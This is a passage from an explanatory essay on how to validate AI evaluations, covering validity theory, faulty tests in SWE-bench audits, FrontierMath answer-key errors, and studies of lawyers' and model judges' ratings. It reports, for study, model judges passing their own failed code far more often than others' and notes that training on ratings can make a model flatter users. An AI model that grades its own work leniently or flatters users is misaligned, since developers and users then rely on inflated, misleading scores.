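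The study also shows why a rater's role matters. People who would pay less for a policy that delivers more may be confused or just have odd preferences. An adviser who recommends paying less for the policy that delivers more has made a mistake, which is why the researchers told the models to act as advisers. Raters who choose the ibuprofen answer that will serve the patient best are also acting as advisers, so they can be wrong even if they all agree. If they instead choose the answer they like best, they can be inconsistent, but it is hard to call them wrong.

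### Validating a claim and choosing a construct

The educational measurement specialist Michael Kane starts from the claim that someone wants to make and tests each inference behind it. Suppose a developer wants to release a model because physicians gave its answers an average of 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness. The argument involves four inferences:

1. Scoring: the physicians applied the rubric as intended.
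2. Generalisation: similar physicians would give similar answers about the same scores.
3. Extrapolation: answers with high scores help the patients who use them.
4. Decision: a model with this average is good enough to release.

Agreement between physicians supports generalisation, but extrapolation requires evidence about patients. On Kane's approach, whether a developer needs a construct distinct from raters' responses depends on what the developer claims. A developer who claims only that physicians like the answers doesn't need one and can stop at generalisation. That claim is easier to defend, but people who see "helpfulness: 4.2" will probably assume the answers help patients.

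In 1989, Samuel Messick treated validity as a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation and use of scores. That judgment takes into account correlations, the content of a rubric, how raters reach their verdicts and the consequences of using the scores. If training on helpfulness ratings makes a model flatter its users, that consequence counts against interpreting the ratings as a measure of helpfulness. Messick's view therefore also requires a construct that the ratings can fail to capture. Borsboom and colleagues would exclude consequences from the definition of validity, because a thermometer still measures temperature when someone misuses the reading.

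None of these theories determines which construct to measure. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence can convince one of them that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Similarly, a company might use "helpful" for answers that satisfy users, while a clinic uses it for answers that lead to safe decisions. Each could develop a valid measure without showing that the other was using the wrong concept.

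Asking experts doesn't turn the choice into a measurement. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes content validity, the degree to which a rubric's items reflect the subject it is supposed to cover, as the kind of validity that is easiest to compute directly. A method that Charles Lawshe published in 1975 asks panel members whether each item is essential. If $n$ of $N$ members say that it is, the item's score is

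$$\frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

If nine out of ten physicians call the warning about bleeding essential, the warning scores 0.8. If all ten call it essential that an answer never alarm the patient, that requirement scores 1. The scores measure how far the panel agrees that an item is essential. That agreement may be a good reason to include the item, but the panel can be wrong about what patients need.

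Chehbouni and colleagues ask people who use model judges to consider whose values their criteria embed, and whether they should evaluate the concept at all. Evidence can inform those decisions, for instance by showing that satisfied users often make unsafe choices. But suppose a list of warning signs makes patients better at recognising internal bleeding and also more anxious. Scores for understanding and reassurance could both be valid, but training on the first would favour including the list, while training on the second would favour leaving it out. Researchers could estimate how much reassurance patients lose for each gain in understanding, but someone would still have to decide how much anxiety the extra understanding is worth.

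## Standards that do not come from raters: code checks, answer keys and constructed quality

Once a clinic has decided how much anxiety it will accept in order to list warning signs, it can check some of its criteria without asking raters to judge the answers. A program can inspect an answer, or someone can compare it with an answer key or a proof. Researchers can also wait for a later outcome, or construct answers with known differences in quality.

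| Standard | What doesn't depend on raters' verdicts | Where human judgment comes back in | Criteria it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | Whether the answer passes the check | Choosing a check that fits the requirement | (a) |
| Answer key or proof | Whether the keyed answer is true, or the proof valid | Writing the question and the key, and matching free text to them | (b) |
| Later outcome | What happens to people who use the answer | Choosing the outcome and ruling out other causes | (c) and parts of (d) |
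| Constructed quality | Which answer contains the deliberate change | Deciding that the change makes the answer worse | (b), (c) and sometimes (d) |

Code can settle criterion (a) by counting words, but it is less useful for criterion (b). A program that searches for "risk" near "bleeding" would pass an answer claiming that ibuprofen doesn't raise the risk of bleeding.

A developer could ask the model whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone on warfarin, and have a program compare its yes or no with an answer key. This tests whether the model can identify this interaction, but not the advice it gives a patient on warfarin who asks about a headache. Someone still has to read that advice and compare it with the key.

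In mathematics, a program can check every step of a formal proof even if nobody knew the result beforehand. People must still judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, collects open problems whose solutions a program can verify. According to its *About FrontierMath*, this requirement favours problems that ask for a concrete object or an algorithm, and it excludes very many important questions.

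The comprehension test for criterion (c) measures a later outcome. For criterion (d), a clinic could likewise count serious bleeds. If 1% of patients who read a good answer had one within a month, compared with 2% of those who read a bad answer, the clinic would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Avoiding bleeds is also only part of what makes one answer better than another.

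In *JudgmentBench*, a study of how lawyers rate legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose not to judge briefs by which side won, because a strong brief can lose when the facts or the law favour the other side. A rating method that predicted court decisions well might only be measuring the strength of the case.

Researchers avoid this problem when they construct the difference in quality themselves. If they delete the warning from a good answer about ibuprofen, they know which version fails criterion (b) before any rater sees it. They can then test whether raters, rubrics or model judges detect the fault, but they can't use this method to determine how good a model's next answer is. To test verdicts on criterion (d), they need a change that makes the answer worse overall, such as deleting the warning. Deleting a friendly greeting may not make it worse.

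### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of programming ability, relies entirely on code checks. Each of its 500 problems is a reported issue that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. A model receives the report and the original code, and writes a fix without seeing the tests. The fix counts as correct only if it passes both the tests that the original code failed and tests that check whether anything else has broken. The result does not depend on any rater's opinion of the fix.

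OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- 35.5% had tests that required particular details of implementation, and so rejected many fixes that worked.
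- 18.8% had tests for features that the problem description didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

One problem asks the model to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developers chose and the description doesn't mention. A model can write a working fix and still fail because it gave the function another name. Checking for that name doesn't depend on raters' opinions, but it reveals very little about whether the fix works. In another problem, the tests cover three issues that the original developers dealt with at once, but the description covers only one of them.

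The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty. Choosing problems this way also makes overly lenient tests hard to find, since models tend to pass them.

An unfair test can measure memory instead of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that its knowledge of the parameter came from the software's release notes. An equally skilled model without that knowledge would probably have failed.

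OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the benchmark's 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a separate review, with five engineers per flagged task, the engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

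Because the filter wasn't limited to problems that models had failed, this audit could also find lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers gave this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Lenient tests raise scores and strict ones lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Both audits relied on human judgment to find faults in a standard meant to work without it. Three experts had reviewed each problem considered for SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it, and they missed many of these faults. But whether the tests are faulty doesn't depend on the engineers' verdicts. Anyone who doubts the verdict on `get_annotation` can write a fix that uses another name, run it, and see that it reads type hints correctly but still fails the tests.

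### Mistakes in the answer key

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The right answer to a mathematical problem doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but an answer key only records what somebody believed it to be.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. A corrected version came out on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

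Errors in grading and errors in the question need different fixes, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one of each from January 2026. For one problem, the grading program was wrong, and when Epoch AI regraded the saved answers, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four variants of GPT-5.2 had answered correctly. For the other, the problem statement was wrong. Regrading couldn't fix this because the models had answered a different question from the one intended, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on that set. Only two variants of GPT-5.2 solved it.

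Errors in a problem can go unnoticed even after it is published. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader reports finding a nonsensical formula in the first public example, apparently before anyone else had told its authors. The problem's author agreed about the formula but thought that calling the whole problem nonsense was too strong.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models on the corrected version, while the models' rankings stayed similar. This would be expected if the errors affected all models alike. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 90%, and one that solves 80% of them scores about 72%. Both scores are too low, but the order is right. The order could change if one model had learned the key's mistakes during training.

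A key for criterion (b) could also go out of date. A key written before anyone suspected that two drugs interact would mark a correct warning about the interaction as an error.

### Measuring a judge's bias towards its own answers

A standard that doesn't come from raters can show how often they make the same mistake, which agreement between them can't. It can also show whose answers they misjudge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used code checks to test whether model judges favour their own outputs.

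Twelve models from five families wrote answers and then judged one another's answers and their own. In the main experiment, the judge received one criterion at a time and decided whether the answer met it. Some criteria came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Others came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The researchers turned each of 5,685 tests for 177 problems into a criterion, so the judge decided whether a program would pass the test.

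The code checks gave the correct verdicts. For each judge $J$ and each model $G$ whose answers it judged, the researchers calculated how often the judge passed criteria that the model had failed:

$$O(J,G) = \frac{\text{criteria that } G \text{ failed but } J \text{ marked as met}}{\text{all criteria that } G \text{ failed}}$$

They then compared the judge's treatment of its own failures with its treatment of failures by models from other families:

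$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average } O(J,G) \text{ for models from other families}}$$

A judge that passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other families' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to all models. The table shows the results for GPT-5 and the largest of the other judges in each family, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

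| Judge | Ratio on IFEval | Ratio on LiveCodeBench | Correct verdicts on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 77% |
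| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 65% |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significantly above 1. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is stronger, with eight judges' ratios significantly above 1. All 12 judges are models from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench and also had by far the highest ratio. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it without learning that its mistakes tended to favour its own programs. The ratio exaggerates the practical effect if a judge hardly ever passes other models' failures. For example, a judge that passes 0.5% of those and 10% of its own has a ratio of 20. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat every test as separate evidence even though a single bug can make a program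 fail many tests.

A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, but that doesn't seem to explain most of the effect. Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately the 12 judges assessed them, and GPT-5's ratio was still about 14, 15 and 7 in the three groups that were hardest to judge.

A shared misunderstanding might explain more of the bias. A model that misreads a programming problem may write a faulty program and then judge it correct because it misreads the problem again. It would make the same mistake about an identical program by another model, so it wouldn't be favouring its own work. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias correlates with judges' ability to recognise their own outputs, which suggests favouritism but doesn't rule out shared misunderstandings. A developer would get inflated scores in either case.

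On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they applied criteria to a single answer. Taking the majority verdict of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

The researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where no program can check most of the criteria, so they used the majority vote of five model judges as the reference. After adjusting for GPT-5's general leniency, they found that it scored its own answers four to five points out of 100 higher than the reference did. That gap may well be bias, given the results on LiveCodeBench, but GPT-5's answers could also have real merits that the other judges missed. There is no way to tell which when the reference is made of model judges' verdicts.

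### Rubrics and comparisons of legal work

Code can't check whether a legal memo is good either. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether lawyers judge such work better with rubrics or by comparing answers in pairs. Using either method to define quality would have settled the comparison in that method's favor, so they tried to build differences in quality into the answers.

The researchers took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to make a clause in a warrant agreement more favourable to the client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each task at each of three levels. The prompts for the three levels differed only in a profile of six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The researchers set all six to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate".

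The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. They alternated between methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
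| Individual judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where the pooled judgments put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation compares the intended order with the order found by pooling all the lawyers' judgments on a task. The researchers pooled the comparisons using Bradley–Terry scores and the rubric scores by averaging them. With three levels, the correlation is 1 if the two orders match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed.

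The comparisons look nearly perfect on this measure, even though a third of them went against the intended order, because the measure pools them. Each pair of levels in each task had 17 comparisons on average. If each lawyer independently chooses the intended answer with a probability of 66.9%, the majority of 17 will choose it about 93% of the time. Pooling doesn't help if a rubric tends to put the levels in the wrong order, because more scores only make that wrong order more certain. The individual figures, 66.9% and 54.2%, therefore better show how much the methods differ for a single lawyer.

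### The part that length played

The answer from the higher intended level was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and "excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones. A program that counted words would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did, so matching it is not enough to show that someone has judged the quality of the legal work.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The "excellent" answer stayed the same, but the model had rewritten the other one to be longer by as much as it had been shorter. If the original answers had 2,000 and 1,000 words, for example, the target for the rewritten one was 3,000. The "excellent" answer's win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

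The researchers estimated the contribution of length by assuming that being longer helps the "excellent" answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points, then

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an $L$ of 13.3, which leaves 7.0 for $Q$. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 94%.

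This doesn't mean that 66% of the advantage was bias, because a longer memo may cover more exceptions and give better reasons, and lawyers would be right to prefer it. The rewriting was assumed to change only length, but it may also have made the answers better or worse in other ways. Generating all three levels at the same length would be a cleaner test of whether lawyers can recognise the other differences.

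### Whether the constructed order was an order of quality

The researchers knew which prompt had produced each answer, but they did not know whether asking for "excellent" work had produced better answers. They relied partly on a lawyer with over 30 years' experience, who reviewed several ways of varying quality and found the differences produced by prompts realistic. They also used GPT-5.4 to compare answers from neighbouring levels. It ranked "excellent" above "good" in 69 of 100 pairs, and "good" above "intermediate" in 67 of 100.

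Setting the standard therefore involved judgments by GPT-5.4 before the 51 lawyers started work. GPT-5.4 compared answers in pairs, which was one of the two methods under test. If pairwise comparison favours longer answers, this check could have favoured them too, although the prompt included an instruction not to reward length for its own sake.

Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice chose the intended answer least often, in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with three years or less did so in 74.6%. The groups had only seven and three lawyers, respectively, so the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, either experience made the lawyers worse judges or the intended order didn't reflect what experienced lawyers value. The study can't show which, because it has no other standard of quality.

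The rubrics that did poorly were supplied by Harvey, and Yang and colleagues say that others might do better. When they compared answers from different levels on single criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The criteria may have missed real differences, or the answers may not have differed much in the respects the criteria covered. In the five rubrics they examined closely, 67 of 84 items related directly to the six qualities in the prompts, mostly to completeness, so the criteria weren't simply about other qualities.

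Model judges produced similar results. All eight that the researchers tried matched the intended order more often when comparing answers than when scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it 89.0% of the time when comparing and 46.5% when scoring. Self-preference can't explain this, because the same model had written both answers in every pair.

GPT-5.4's rubric scores suggest another explanation, which is that the "excellent" answers contained more mistakes as well as more useful analysis. GPT-5.4 gave them an average of 10.3 points for meeting criteria, compared with 9.4 for "intermediate" answers, but it also deducted more for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material (3.0 points against 1.9). The "excellent" answers therefore scored slightly lower overall, which could be fair. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores, though, so this doesn't explain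 the lawyers' result.

Researchers would face the same doubts if they asked a model for an "excellent" and an "intermediate" answer about ibuprofen. A safer method would be to take a good answer and replace its warning about bleeding with an equally long sentence about drinking enough water. Researchers could then use medical evidence to show why the altered version was worse. Raters who preferred the original would show that they notice a missing warning, but not that they can weigh brevity against detail.
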